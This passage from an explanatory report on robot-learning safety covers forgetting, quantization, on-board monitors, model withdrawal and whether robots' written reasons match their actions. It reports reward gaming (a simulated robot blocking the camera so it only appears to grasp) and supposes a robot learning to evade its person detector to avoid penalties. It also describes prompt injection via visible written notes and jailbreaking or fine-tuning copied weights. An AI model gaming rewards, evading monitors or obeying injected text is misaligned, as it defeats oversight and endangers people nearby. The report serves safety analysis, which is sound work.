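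### Forgetting earlier skills

Training on a new task changes weights that earlier skills also depend on, and those skills can collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured this on real robot arms running π0.5. The model learned five one-arm tasks in sequence and, separately, five two-arm tasks in sequence. The tasks included stacking, hanging and folding. Scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit for incomplete attempts.

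| Training | One arm | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

Without replay, the first two one-arm tasks ended at 20 and 0. Models trained on those tasks alone scored 100 and 97.5.

Replay means mixing stored demonstrations of old tasks into the training for a new one. Zhu and colleagues found that storing 2% of the demonstrations was enough to prevent any average loss on earlier tasks, while storing 0.2% led to a loss of about nine points. Performance on earlier tasks also fell by 21 points when only 5% of training batches came from stored demonstrations.

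*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar results, despite its title. In its simulated tasks too, the models resisted forgetting only with replay. On one set of ten tasks, π0 lost an average of 70 percentage points on earlier tasks without replay and none with it. Pretraining helped when little data was kept for replay. With 2% kept, large pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points, while small models trained from scratch lost 40 to 50.

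The same experiments tried limiting how far the weights may move. The method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

$F_i$ estimates how much the old tasks depend on weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty barely helped, as π0 still lost 61 points, and another model, GR00T N1.5, lost 77 points with it and 75 without it.

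Both papers measured skill but not caution. Replay protects only what the stored examples show. Suppose one of 500 kettle demonstrations shows a person stopping because a child came near. If engineers keep ten demonstrations at random, they have a 2% chance of keeping that one. They should therefore choose safety examples deliberately, as CogRun does by keeping rescues in a separate buffer.

In the simulated experiments, a few steps of fine-tuning also quickly restored skills that had seemed lost. This helps a maker repair a robot, but it is a problem for unlearning, which means training a model to lose a dangerous ability. A robot that no longer throws knives in tests may still have most of that ability in its weights, and later training on a harmless throwing task might bring it back. Unlearning should not count as a safeguard until the ability has stayed lost through further training.

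### Losing refusals and caution

Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have shown this repeatedly with chatbots, sometimes even when the training data was harmless. VLAs are built on similar language models, so robots could plausibly have the same problem, but there is little direct evidence of it.

Qin and colleagues taught refusals to agents based on models ranging from small open ones to the largest commercial ones. The agents learned general caution instead of the operator's specific rule. A kettle robot taught not to pour near hands might similarly become reluctant to pour at all. The experiments show that a trained refusal may extend beyond the cases engineers intended, but they don't show whether later training removes it.

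Learning from success and failure adds another danger, because a robot that refuses a task does not complete it. If the kettle robot stops because a hand is beside the mug, the operator may record a failure because the mug is empty. FERT would then take the moments before the stop, find successful pours that looked similar, and train on those more often. The robot would learn to keep pouring in the situation where it was right to stop.

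This is an inference from the method and did not happen in the experiments, where the tasks involved no such hazard. A third label, "correctly stopped", would probably fix the problem if operators could apply it to an attempt and the software treated that attempt as an example to copy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* also leaves the demonstrations and human corrections from the initial phase out of FERT's training data, so any caution they contained is not replayed.

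### Rewards met in unintended ways

A robot that learns from reward improves at whatever the reward measures. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was trained to grasp an object using people's judgements of video clips. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

Amin and colleagues give a milder example from a real laundry robot, which often folded T-shirts with the collar facing down. When they counted only shirts with the collar centred and facing up as successes, two rounds of learning raised the success rate to 97%. The robot learned to meet the stricter definition, and it would presumably have learned to meet a careless one too.

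RECAP's reward penalizes time but not danger. At 50 actions a second, a robot loses 150 points for spending three seconds waiting for a child, the same as for three seconds of fumbling. Spilled coffee counts as a failure in the espresso task only because the researchers listed it as a critical mistake, and their list doesn't include a near miss with someone's hand.

CogRun's reward includes safety, but the weights printed in the paper give progress far more influence. One term subtracts 0.02 times the squared distance to the goal, or 18 points per step at the start of a 30-metre route if the software measures distance in metres. Moving half a metre closer from there reduces that penalty by about 0.6 points per step, while an intervention by the safety agent deducts 0.5. Another term rewards the absolute value of forward speed, so it gives walking backward the same reward as walking forward.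 Cai and colleagues report no such behaviour, and the distance term discourages it. The robot's safety still depends on the outer layer, because the reward alone would allow a good deal of risk.

Penalising interventions can backfire. If a kettle robot loses points whenever its person detector stops it, it can improve its score by keeping away from people, or by working where the detector is more likely to miss them. Engineers can reduce the problem by setting a separate limit on harm during training, as SafeVLA did.

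### What it costs to test again

A maker that wants to show that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 trials can run it until the result would be very unlikely for a worse policy. If the failure probability is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the maker needs

$$(1-0.001)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

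That is about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even a good policy that fails only once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of failing at least once in those 3,000, and after one failure the maker needs about 4,700 trials in total.

The best robot results fall far short of this. Packing 118 of 120 phone boxes correctly is consistent with a true failure rate between about 0.5% and 6%.

Whether 3,000 trials are practical depends on how many robots share the policy. Packing a phone box takes two to three minutes, so the trials would take one robot about 125 hours of continuous work, or 96 robots less than an hour and a half, plus time for resets. A kettle robot that learned alone and made four trips a day would need just over two years. If 10,000 such robots each changed their own policy, one round of tests would take 30 million trips, and every policy would have changed again by the time the tests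 finished.

Retesting only the skill that an update was meant to improve can miss damage to other skills. Zhu and colleagues found that training on later tasks wiped out a skill that nobody had meant to change. A maker can spend less on testing by updating the policy less often. It could collect experience for a month, train once, and test that version before a staged release. During fleet training, by contrast, robots may be running several versions at once, none of which has been used for long.

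### A safeguard that needs testing only once

Supporters of outer safeguards reply that most of this testing is unnecessary. If a fixed layer prevents harm whatever the policy outputs, its maker can test that layer once and let the policy change. In *Robot learning on the edge*, Berrueta (2025) describes autonomous racing software that learns settings to shorten lap times, while a separate controller, which plans ahead with a model of the car, makes the final safety decisions. He concludes that the method can go straight onto a real car.

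The reply is sound if the safeguard is fixed. But Berrueta's list of learned settings includes the margin to the edge of the track. Risking a few centimetres may be acceptable in a race, but a kettle robot must not be able to tune its own distance from people. The learner should not be able to change the safeguard's limits, code or sensor settings.

The original test must also have covered anything a future policy could do. A policy that learns to work faster may drive the robot at 1.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s, which increases the stopping distance from 27 to 53 centimetres if the brakes and delay stay the same. A safeguard set to act at 30 centimetres would then fail, even though it had passed every test with the slower policy. Engineers avoid this by enforcing a maximum speed and testing at that speed. New brakes, a heavier load or a moved camera would still require a new test.

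Safety also depends on how often the policy relies on the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard fails once in 10,000 interventions. If the robot needs it once a day, the safeguard will fail about once every 27 years. If a later policy needs it 20 times a day, it will fail about once every 16 months, even though the safeguard has not changed. Makers should therefore count interventions after every update and roll back any version that causes many more.

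Even a safeguard that meets all these conditions would not guard against most scalds, so it suits CogRun's forest walk better than pouring tea. A maker could reasonably let the kettle robot adjust its route and grip at home, within fixed limits on speed and force. The maker should freeze the part that decides when to pour, and change it only in retested versions.

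## Does running on board make a robot safer or harder to oversee?

Somebody has to choose which computer runs the kettle robot's policy. If the policy runs inside the robot, a broken internet connection can't stop it halfway through a pour, and pictures of the family can stay in the house. Cai and colleagues ran CogRun on board partly because they consider the delay from a distant server too long for urgent decisions. But an on-board model has to share a small computer with its safety checks. The maker also sees less of what the robot does, and the customer holds the model's weights.

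### The layer missing from an offline robot

Google DeepMind's on-board model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, outputs only numbers that move the robot. In the model card, Google DeepMind counts this as a safety advantage because the model can't produce harmful text. The robot could still spill hot water on someone, however, and without text output the model can't explain to its owner why it has stopped or check with them whether the kettle is full.

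The developers tested the model on specific robots for collision rates, quality of motion and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, but the card doesn't give the results. The card covers mainly two-armed robots that stand in place, and excludes whole-body control and mobile robots. A company that mounts the model on a wheeled base would have to do most of the safety evaluation itself.

The card recommends pairing the model with an embodied reasoning model, such as Gemini Robotics ER 2, to handle semantic safety, and with low-level controllers to plan collision-free movements and manage balance and force. It also recommends functional safety mechanisms specific to each type of robot. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), for the first version, already advised adding a reasoning model, even though it claimed that the on-board VLA performed about as well as the company's flagship.

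Developers reach ER 2 through an online interface. Google DeepMind's model card mentions no version that customers could install on a robot, though it doesn't rule one out. A robot running On-Device 2 without a connection therefore lacks the recommended semantic layer, unless its maker adds a different reasoning model. Without that layer, the robot could still avoid hitting a child with its arm, but it would have no separate check on whether it should be pouring at all.

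A maker could have the kettle robot use the hosted supervisor while the connection works. If the connection fails, fixed code would make the robot put the kettle down and carry only cold, unbreakable things until it can reach the supervisor again.

### What a monitor costs on the robot

The maker could also put a smaller supervisor on board, but it would use time, memory and power that the VLA also needs. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) measured these demands for a system with two safety parts. A learned model predicts the consequences of 16 candidate movements over the next two seconds and ranks them by risk and progress. A fixed shield, which contains a model of the robot's shape, joint limits and braking, rejects any movement that breaks a limit, and the learned model can never override it.

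The learned part ran on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer made for robots, and then on a desktop graphics card connected by a fast local network.

| | On the robot | On a nearby computer |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time to rank the movements | 590 ms | 165 ms |
| Time exceeded by the slowest 1% | 870 ms | 310 ms |
| Time for the fixed shield, always on the robot | 14 ms | 14 ms |
| Power used | 48 W | 310 W, plus about 14 W on the robot |

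Running on board removed a network delay of about 9 milliseconds, but the slower processor added far more delay than that. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 89 centimetres while the on-board processor finishes the ranking, 25 centimetres when the nearby computer does the ranking instead, and 2 centimetres while the shield checks a movement. A distant data centre would add more delay than a local network.

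The network also failed sometimes. Zhong and colleagues report that 0.4% of decisions missed a 300-millisecond deadline, after which the robot fell back on its own computer. That figure is probably too low, since the slowest 1% of decisions took more than 310 milliseconds. Even at 0.4%, a robot that makes six decisions a second would miss a deadline about every 40 seconds.

In 600 simulated runs per design, the robot without safeguards collided in 18% of runs and completed its task in 54%. With the shield alone, it collided in 4% and succeeded in 55%, and with both parts it collided in 3% and succeeded in 62%. The fixed shield, which needs fewer resources than the learned part, therefore prevented most of the collisions, while the learned part mainly improved task success. This supports Barez's view for collisions, but not for scalds. The test was also a simulation, run by researchers who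 work for a robotics company.

Other learned monitors look faster partly because developers timed them on bigger machines. The monitor in *Foresight* (2026) takes 183 milliseconds per call on an H200, a data-centre processor. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes a much lighter monitor but gives its speed on a workstation graphics card. According to *ReAP* (2026), many monitors that work from camera images rely on vision-language models with billions of parameters, so they need much more computation than light checks at every step.

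The learned monitors that add the least computation reuse signals the VLA already produces. *Foresight* timed the added networks at less than a millisecond, though the full monitor is slow. A maker could easily fit such a network on a robot. But if the VLA's image encoder misses a hand, a monitor that uses the same signals will probably miss it too.

Power and heat also limit what a robot can run. At 48 watts, the computer would use almost 5% of a one-kilowatt-hour battery every hour. The survey *Physical AI* lists overheating, which makes a processor slow down, among the faults that can delay a robot's control. Engineers should therefore measure how long their safety checks take on a hot computer that is also running the VLA, and reserve a processor for the checks that must never be late, as CogRun partly does.

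### Making the model smaller

To free memory for a monitor, engineers can store the VLA's weights with fewer bits, which is called quantization. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, a 14-gigabyte model shrinks to 3.5 gigabytes. The simplest method rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $s$:

$$\hat w = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

Four bits can represent 16 values. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, values spaced 0.1 apart cover the range, and a weight of 0.234 rounds to 0.2. Each rounding error is small, but the errors can build up over a task.

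*LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) tested several ways of doing this on four VLAs in more than 180,000 simulated runs. The runs covered ordinary tabletop tasks and the same tasks with changes such as a moved camera, different lighting or a reworded instruction. One of the methods, AWQ, is a general technique for language models, while QuantVLA and the method in *ActQuant* (2026) are specifically for VLAs. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, from the same model at 16 bits.

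| Model | Method | Ordinary tasks | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Plain rounding, 4 bits | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5 | ActQuant, 4 bits | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5 | ActQuant, 3 bits | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | ActQuant, 4 bits | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| GR00T N1.5 | QuantVLA, 4 bits | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.7 | −4.3 |

Plain rounding to 4 bits did not measurably harm π0.5. When compression did reduce performance, the losses were larger under changed conditions, which are common in homes. Under the strongest changes, compressing GR00T N1.5 with QuantVLA lowered its success rate from 56.2% to 43.8%. A maker that tested the compressed model only on ordinary tasks would have missed this drop.

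Quantization also saved memory but not time. On a Jetson AGX Thor, a newer robot computer, 4-bit versions of π0.5 needed less than half the memory, but every 4-bit model that Bukhari and colleagues timed there ran 13% to 93% slower than its 16-bit original. Their measurements on a data-centre processor suggest that this happens because the compressed part of π0.5 spends its time on arithmetic, so loading smaller weights helps little, and unpacking them adds work.

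A slower model can also perform worse. A second survey titled *Physical AI* cites an older experiment with OpenVLA on real robots, with 80 attempts per setting. The robots succeeded in 71.3% of attempts at full precision and 71.9% at 4 bits, but only 58.1% at 8 bits. The model's developers attributed the drop to the 8-bit version's extra computing time, which changed how the robots moved.

Results get much less predictable when engineers also round activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. In *VLAQuantBench* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), three of four VLAs failed every run on the main benchmark after simple rounding of both weights and activations to 4 bits. With 8 bits for both, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate still fell from 97.5% to 2.5% on one group of tasks. It recovered almost completely when the researchers left a single layer of 28,672 weights at its original precision.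 In part of π0.5, rounding 41 more layers raised success from 7% to 70.5%. Engineers therefore can't predict performance by adding up the effects of separate changes, and have to test the exact version they ship.

Makers can also remove parts of a network. *Dense to MoE Adaptation for Compact Vision Language Action Policies* (2026) reduced the memory π0.5 needed on a physical robot from 9.16 to 7.48 gigabytes. Success rates fell by two or three points on three tasks and rose by 3.5 on the fourth, but folding a towel took 39% longer. On very cheap hardware, even a compressed model is too slow. The small model in *Lite VLA* (2025) took about 18 minutes for one pass on a Raspberry Pi 4, and about two minutes when compressed to 4 bits.

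### Does a compressed robot stay careful?

All these tests count completed tasks, so they can miss unsafe behavior along the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) describes one successful run in which the contact force exceeded the limit for a single control step, and another in which the robot pushed a nearby object out of place. A compressed model could do such things more often and keep the same success rate.

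The most direct evidence on caution comes from a toy driving simulator. In *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) removed 92% of the weights from a small driving network and retrained it to imitate the original. The pruned network passed all five driving tests. They then made two 8-bit versions of it. One stopped correctly at the stop line but often never started again. The other, trained to cope with 8-bit numbers, drove over the line in four of eight runs on one test and seven of eight on another.

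The version that ran the stop line would have scored better in a comparison of recorded actions. The original, larger network passed every test at 8 bits, so the failure came from combining the two kinds of compression. The smaller network had only 6,210 weights left, and Irfan and colleagues warn that large models may behave differently. But a kettle robot also has to stop for a child and then carry on, so its maker should test that behaviour separately after every compression.

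Compression may weaken other safeguards too. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization usually makes language models less safe, although it can also make them refuse more. For robot vision, *Recti-Q* (2026) warns that a compressed network can become less reliable in changed conditions while keeping its ordinary accuracy. A maker that compresses the person detector along with the VLA could weaken the filter meant to catch the VLA's mistakes. *ActQuant* warns that cheaper on-board models make it easier to put robots where few people supervise them, and that the compressed models can fail in subtly different ways.

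### When nobody answers the call for help

A robot can run its whole policy on board and still depend on a connection, because it may need a person's help. Robotaxis drive using onboard computers, yet Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing on 20 December 2025, during a power cut that at one point affected 130,000 customers in the city.

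Waymo says its cars can handle dark traffic lights, Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports. According to the company, the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that answers came late.

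Waymo supplied the number of crossings itself, but an outside expert reached a similar view. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended the service earlier. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out cellular networks. Some cars may therefore have been unable to reach anyone, but it is unclear how many.

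Simple arithmetic shows why help runs out so suddenly. If $N$ robots each make $\lambda$ requests an hour, and a request takes a worker $s$ hours, the company needs at least

$$c = N\lambda s$$

workers to keep up. Suppose 1,000 robots each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. Four workers can manage that, and a cautious company might employ six. If a power cut makes every robot ask three times an hour, the company needs 100. The six workers can answer 180 of the 3,000 requests that arrive in the first hour, and a robot that asks at the end of that hour would wait more than 15 hours for its turn.

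Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so remote workers may have to free them in the right order. Koopman wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake.

A power cut could affect home robots in much the same way. The lights and wireless router would fail in every home on a street, and the robots would all need help just when they could no longer ask for it. Google DeepMind's safety benchmark rewards models for asking a person when they are uncertain, but asking is a safeguard only if someone answers. The maker should test the kettle robot with nobody responding. The robot would pass if it put the kettle down somewhere stable and out of a child's reach, told the household and waited.

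### What an attacker can still do offline

A connection that lets workers help a robot may also let an attacker control it, which is one reason for the FCC's restrictions on foreign-made robots. Security researchers have disclosed flaws in commercial robots that could give outsiders access over the internet. Keeping the robot offline removes that route, but researchers have also disclosed flaws in short-range wireless functions, such as those used to set up a new robot. Someone standing outside the house could exploit such a flaw even if the robot were offline, unless the maker had also switched off the radio.

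An attacker may not need a network connection to reach a robot. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, classify attacks by where they first enter the system and find twelve entry points. Network connections and external services make up part of one. The others include training data, memory, sensors and the user's instructions. In one kind of attack, which would also work on an offline robot, somebody leaves written text where the camera will see it, such as a note on a kitchen counter. The model reads the text correctly but treats it as a command.

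Liu and colleagues reviewed 58 attacks and 61 defences up to August 2026 and found relatively little research on networking and the software that connects a robot's parts. They caution that the number of papers on an attack does not measure how often it happens. There is therefore too little evidence to estimate how much risk a home would avoid by keeping its robot offline.

On-board models also let a customer who can copy the weights try thousands of harmful requests on a private computer until one works, and that request may then work on every robot with the same model. With a hosted service, the maker can notice the attempts and close the account. The customer could also fine-tune the copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Makers can make both attacks harder by encrypting the weights and building robots that run only approved versions, but the robot still has to decrypt the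 weights to use them. Google DeepMind currently limits the risk by giving On-Device 2 only to selected testers.

A disclosed flaw also stays open on an offline robot until somebody installs the repair.

### Withdrawing a faulty model

A maker can't withdraw a faulty model until it learns of the fault. Offline robots can store records of near misses and send them later, but they can't report them as they happen. In the staged release described earlier, 100 robots produced about 14 spills close to someone in a week. If only a fifth of the robots had connected by the end of that week, the maker would have learned of about three spills and might have gone ahead with the release.

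Once the maker replaces a hosted model, every robot uses the new version from its next request. Physical Intelligence says that it can rapidly update the models behind its service. With on-board models, every robot needs the new file, and some may be in a basement, on a remote farm or switched off in a cupboard. If each robot connects at random, on average once every $\tau$ days, the number still running the faulty version after $t$ days is

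$$N(t) = N_0\, e^{-t/\tau}$$

In a fleet of 10,000 robots that connect once a month on average, about 7,900 would still have the faulty model a week after the maker had the repair ready, and 3,700 would still have it after 30 days. In total, the fleet would spend 300,000 robot-days with the faulty model. If each robot makes four trips a day and the fault scalds someone once in 10,000 trips, about 120 people would be scalded in that time. If a hosted service took an hour to switch versions, the expected number would be about 0.2. Robots that never connect would add to the 120 for as long as they stayed in use.

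A partly connected fleet can have some benefits of both designs. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but three days after the power cut the company said it would update software across its fleet to handle such events better, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

Switching off a hosted model quickly can also be dangerous. If the maker does so while the robot is carrying a kettle, the robot needs enough software on board to put the kettle down.

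A maker could give on-board models permissions that expire. The robot would need to connect every 14 days to confirm that its model was still approved. If it didn't, it would keep working but stop handling hot liquids and sharp tools. In the example, this would limit the expected number of scalds after withdrawal to 56, even if no robot ever connected again. A robot in a forest might need a permission that lasts for months, which is easier to justify where there are no children or hot liquids.

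## Do explanations show why the robot acted, and do they help people?

A maker that withdraws a faulty model still has to find the fault, or the next version may have it too. The maker would naturally start with the robot's own account. Suppose the kettle robot poured water over someone's hand, and its log contains the sentence "the area around the mug is clear". That sentence may describe the mistake that led the robot to pour, or it may have had no influence on the arm.

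An explanation is faithful if it identifies what caused the action. It is useful if people who have it do better than people who don't, for instance by stopping a bad pour or repairing the right part. A printout of all seven billion weights in a model would be completely faithful but help nobody, and a beep can prevent a hand injury without giving any reason for the robot's action.

Written reasoning can also improve the robot's own performance. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call such reasoning "functional" and point out that it need not be faithful. The gains that Google DeepMind measured when its robots wrote out their reasoning before moving therefore don't show that the texts gave the real reasons for the robots' actions.

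### Reading a network's internal numbers

Researchers can check a robot's account against the network that moved it. Each layer of a VLA turns its input into a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates some fact, such as the gripper's height or speed, from those numbers:

$$\hat\xi = w^\top q + b$$

Here $q$ is the list of activations, $\hat\xi$ is the estimate, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers that researchers fit on recorded examples with known correct answers. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted such probes to OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. The probes recovered information about both the robot's state and its actions, though the state was generally easier to recover.

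A probe that accurately predicts a piece of information from a policy's internal activations shows that the information is present there, but not that the policy uses it to choose actions.

Probes also find only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for recurring patterns without being given a list. It rewrites the activations as a combination of a few patterns, or features, from a large collection:

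$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(E(q-b)\big), \qquad \hat q = E^\top f + b$$

The matrix $E$ holds the patterns, and TopK keeps the $k$ strongest and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts $E$ and $b$ until the rebuilt activations $\hat q$ are close to the originals. Researchers then look at what the robot was doing whenever a feature was active and give the feature a name, such as "approaching the object".

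Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 of these autoencoders on five VLAs, with $k$ set to 64, and found features for 79 concepts. Their results also show that an autoencoder can reproduce most of the variation in a model's activations and still lose information the robot needs. One autoencoder for π0.5, which averaged the activations over the steps of an action chunk, reproduced more than 95% of their variation, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when it ran on the reconstructed activations. The lost information included the difference between approaching an object and having finished with it.

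Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model, probably because the network stores the same concept in several places. An investigator who finds a feature named "hand nearby" would therefore have to change the feature and see whether the arm moves differently.

### Changing the numbers and watching the arm

Steering means changing a network's activations while the robot runs. If adding a direction that researchers labelled "slow" makes the arm slow down, the direction has some causal influence on the arm, which a probe alone can't establish.

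Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) were the first to try this on large robot models, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They worked out which words each neuron made more likely, picked groups of neurons associated with words such as "fast" or "slow", and fixed their activity at a chosen level. In simulation, a gripper controlled by the OpenVLA model moved about 28% further on average when they fixed the "fast" group than when they fixed the "slow" one.

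The researchers then tested π0-FAST on a real arm, with ten runs per setting. Steering toward "low" made the arm carry a toy penguin along the lowest path, and steering toward "slow" made the model propose the smallest movements. Steering toward "high" and "fast" made little difference. The speed result is weaker evidence because the arm carried out only the unsteered movements, not the ones the model proposed under steering.

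Häon and colleagues warn that a group of neurons labelled "slow" may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". A robot that slows down when it has already tilted a kettle over someone's hand would pour more water on the hand.

Buurmeijer and colleagues steer with a probe, and make the smallest change that brings its estimate back within a limit. If the estimate is above the highest allowed value $\xi_{\max}$, they add

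$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

to the activations. Suppose a layer had only two activations, 0.12 and 0.11, and the probe's weights were 3 and 4, with $b$ at zero. The estimated speed would be 0.8 metres per second. With a limit of 0.5, the formula subtracts 0.036 from the first activation and 0.048 from the second, and the new estimate is exactly 0.5.

In trials with π0.5, in simulation and on a real arm, the method kept the robot within its limits more often without harming its performance on the task, and added about 1% to the computing time. But it guarantees only that the probe's estimate stays within the limits. If the probe misjudges the speed, the arm can still go too fast, so a maker should use steering for preferences and enforce hard limits with a filter that measures the arm directly.

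Steering can work even when nobody knows what the direction means. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell the activations of successful runs from those of failed ones, then used the classifiers' weights as steering directions. On 15 simulated tasks with unfamiliar layouts or backgrounds, π0.5's success rate rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. The researchers had to test whether to add or subtract each direction, and they caution that a direction can predict failure without causing it. The method gives makers a useful repair, but investigators can't learn from it why the robot had been failing.

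### Information that is present and unused

A π0.5 robot that has learned to put a tin of soup in a basket may drop the tin on the floor if someone moves the basket five centimetres. Grant and colleagues wanted to know whether such a robot understands the task or repeats a movement toward a place it remembers.

Researchers recorded the activations in the part of the network that generates movements while the robot did one task. They then gave the robot a different scene and instruction, and replaced the new activations with the recorded ones. If the recording held something like "pick up the cup", the robot should have looked for the cup in the new scene. Instead, the robot controlled by π0.5 followed the path of the old task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. Random changes of the same size to the activations did not have this effect. The rate was 96.4% for an improved version of OpenVLA,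 but only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA.

On a real robot arm, recorded activations from a block-stacking task overrode the instruction to pick up a soft toy in 26 of 26 trials. Activations from the soft-toy task overrode the block-stacking instruction in 18 of 26. The researchers then moved the object from the recorded task 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper there, even when the spot was empty.

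The experiment shows that by the time the signal reaches the late layers of the movement generator, it contains a position in space, not an object to find. It doesn't show that π0.5 can't locate objects, because the same robot went to the object's new position when left alone.

Probes on the late layers could identify the category of instruction the robot had received, such as a correct, empty or negated one, with over 99% accuracy, but the robots often didn't follow the instruction. When the instruction was "do not" followed by the task, π0.5 completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% when told to do it. The instruction affected π0.5's behavior mainly when the scene didn't make the goal clear. On a set of tasks that share one scene, an empty instruction cut its success from 92.6% to 5.8%.

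The kettle robot could therefore pour when its owner says "do not pour", even though a probe would detect the negation in the robot's model. Those 30 trials used simple simulated tasks, and a supervising model might catch the instruction before the robot acts. Even so, a maker should test negated instructions on the arm itself.

Grant and colleagues conclude from their probes that the connection between instruction and scene survives, and that the fault lies later, in the action pathway. Another explanation, which they cite, is that fine-tuning disturbs the image encoder. A maker who believed the wrong explanation would retrain the wrong part. The probe result alone can't show which is right, because recognising the category of an instruction is much easier than knowing where the basket is. The experiments that replaced activations are stronger evidence.

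### Rewriting the robot's reasons

Some VLAs write a short plan before each movement, and this text is the easiest explanation for an owner or investigator to read. The results of the robot's movements can differ from the plan, a mismatch that *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap".

Researchers can test for the gap by replacing the text and watching the arm. In the notation used earlier, they compare the robot's ordinary behaviour with

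$$\pi_\theta\big(a \mid o,\, l,\, \mathrm{do}(z = z')\big)$$

where $z$ is the text the robot wrote, $z'$ is the replacement, and "do" means that the researchers put it there themselves. The camera images $o$ and the instruction $l$ stay the same. If the robot wrote "the hand is clear, pour" and the researchers change it to "the hand is in the way, stop", a robot that acts on its text should stop.

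*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on DeepThinkVLA, which writes a text before every ten steps of movement. The model repeated the same 100 simulated episodes with different texts.

| Text the robot acted on | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| A correct one | 89% |
| Its own, with claims about what it holds reversed | 87% |
| Its own, with the objects changed | 87% |
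| Its own, with the positions changed | 88% |
| Its own, with the chosen action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though 100 episodes are too few to rule out an effect of up to about ten points. The edits did change the movements, and the gripper's commands differed from the original in 19% to 27% of the edited chunks. But gibberish changed the commands about as much as reversing the meaning did.

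The researchers also compared the robot's stated intentions with its finger movements. When the robot announced a grasp or release in text, its fingers moved the right way in 9.0% of cases, the wrong way in 14.9%, and not noticeably in the rest. Some of the cases without movement may not be errors, since a robot can announce a grasp while its arm is still on the way. The wrong movements are harder to explain this way. When the robot announced a release, its gripper closed almost three times as often as it opened.

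In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with the same model. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the robot's text or in both, and ran 600 simulated attempts per combination on ten tasks that share one scene.

| Instruction | Robot's text | Success, compared with no changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Names swapped | 20.8 points lower |
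| Names swapped | Written from the wrong instruction | 85.8 points lower |
| Names swapped | Correct | 38.0 points lower |

A correct text therefore recovered 47.8 points, more than half of the drop caused by the wrong instruction. The text must have influenced the arm, because nothing else the robot received still specified the right goal. Trinh and colleagues had expected a larger recovery, predicting before the run that a gap of 5 to 15 points would remain.

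The most likely way to reconcile the two studies is that DeepThinkVLA uses its text when it has no better source of information. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks in which only language determines the goal, and found that wrong texts lowered performance mostly on those tasks. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so the robot could mostly do without the text. This doesn't fully reconcile the studies, since Trinh and colleagues also measured a drop in performance with a correct instruction.

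The kettle robot's maker therefore has to test whether the robot's text about a hand in the way affects what the robot does. A robot may act on its text about which object to fetch but not on its text about the hand, because it also has a picture of the hand. Neither study of DeepThinkVLA included a hazard like this.

### A driving model that acts on its text

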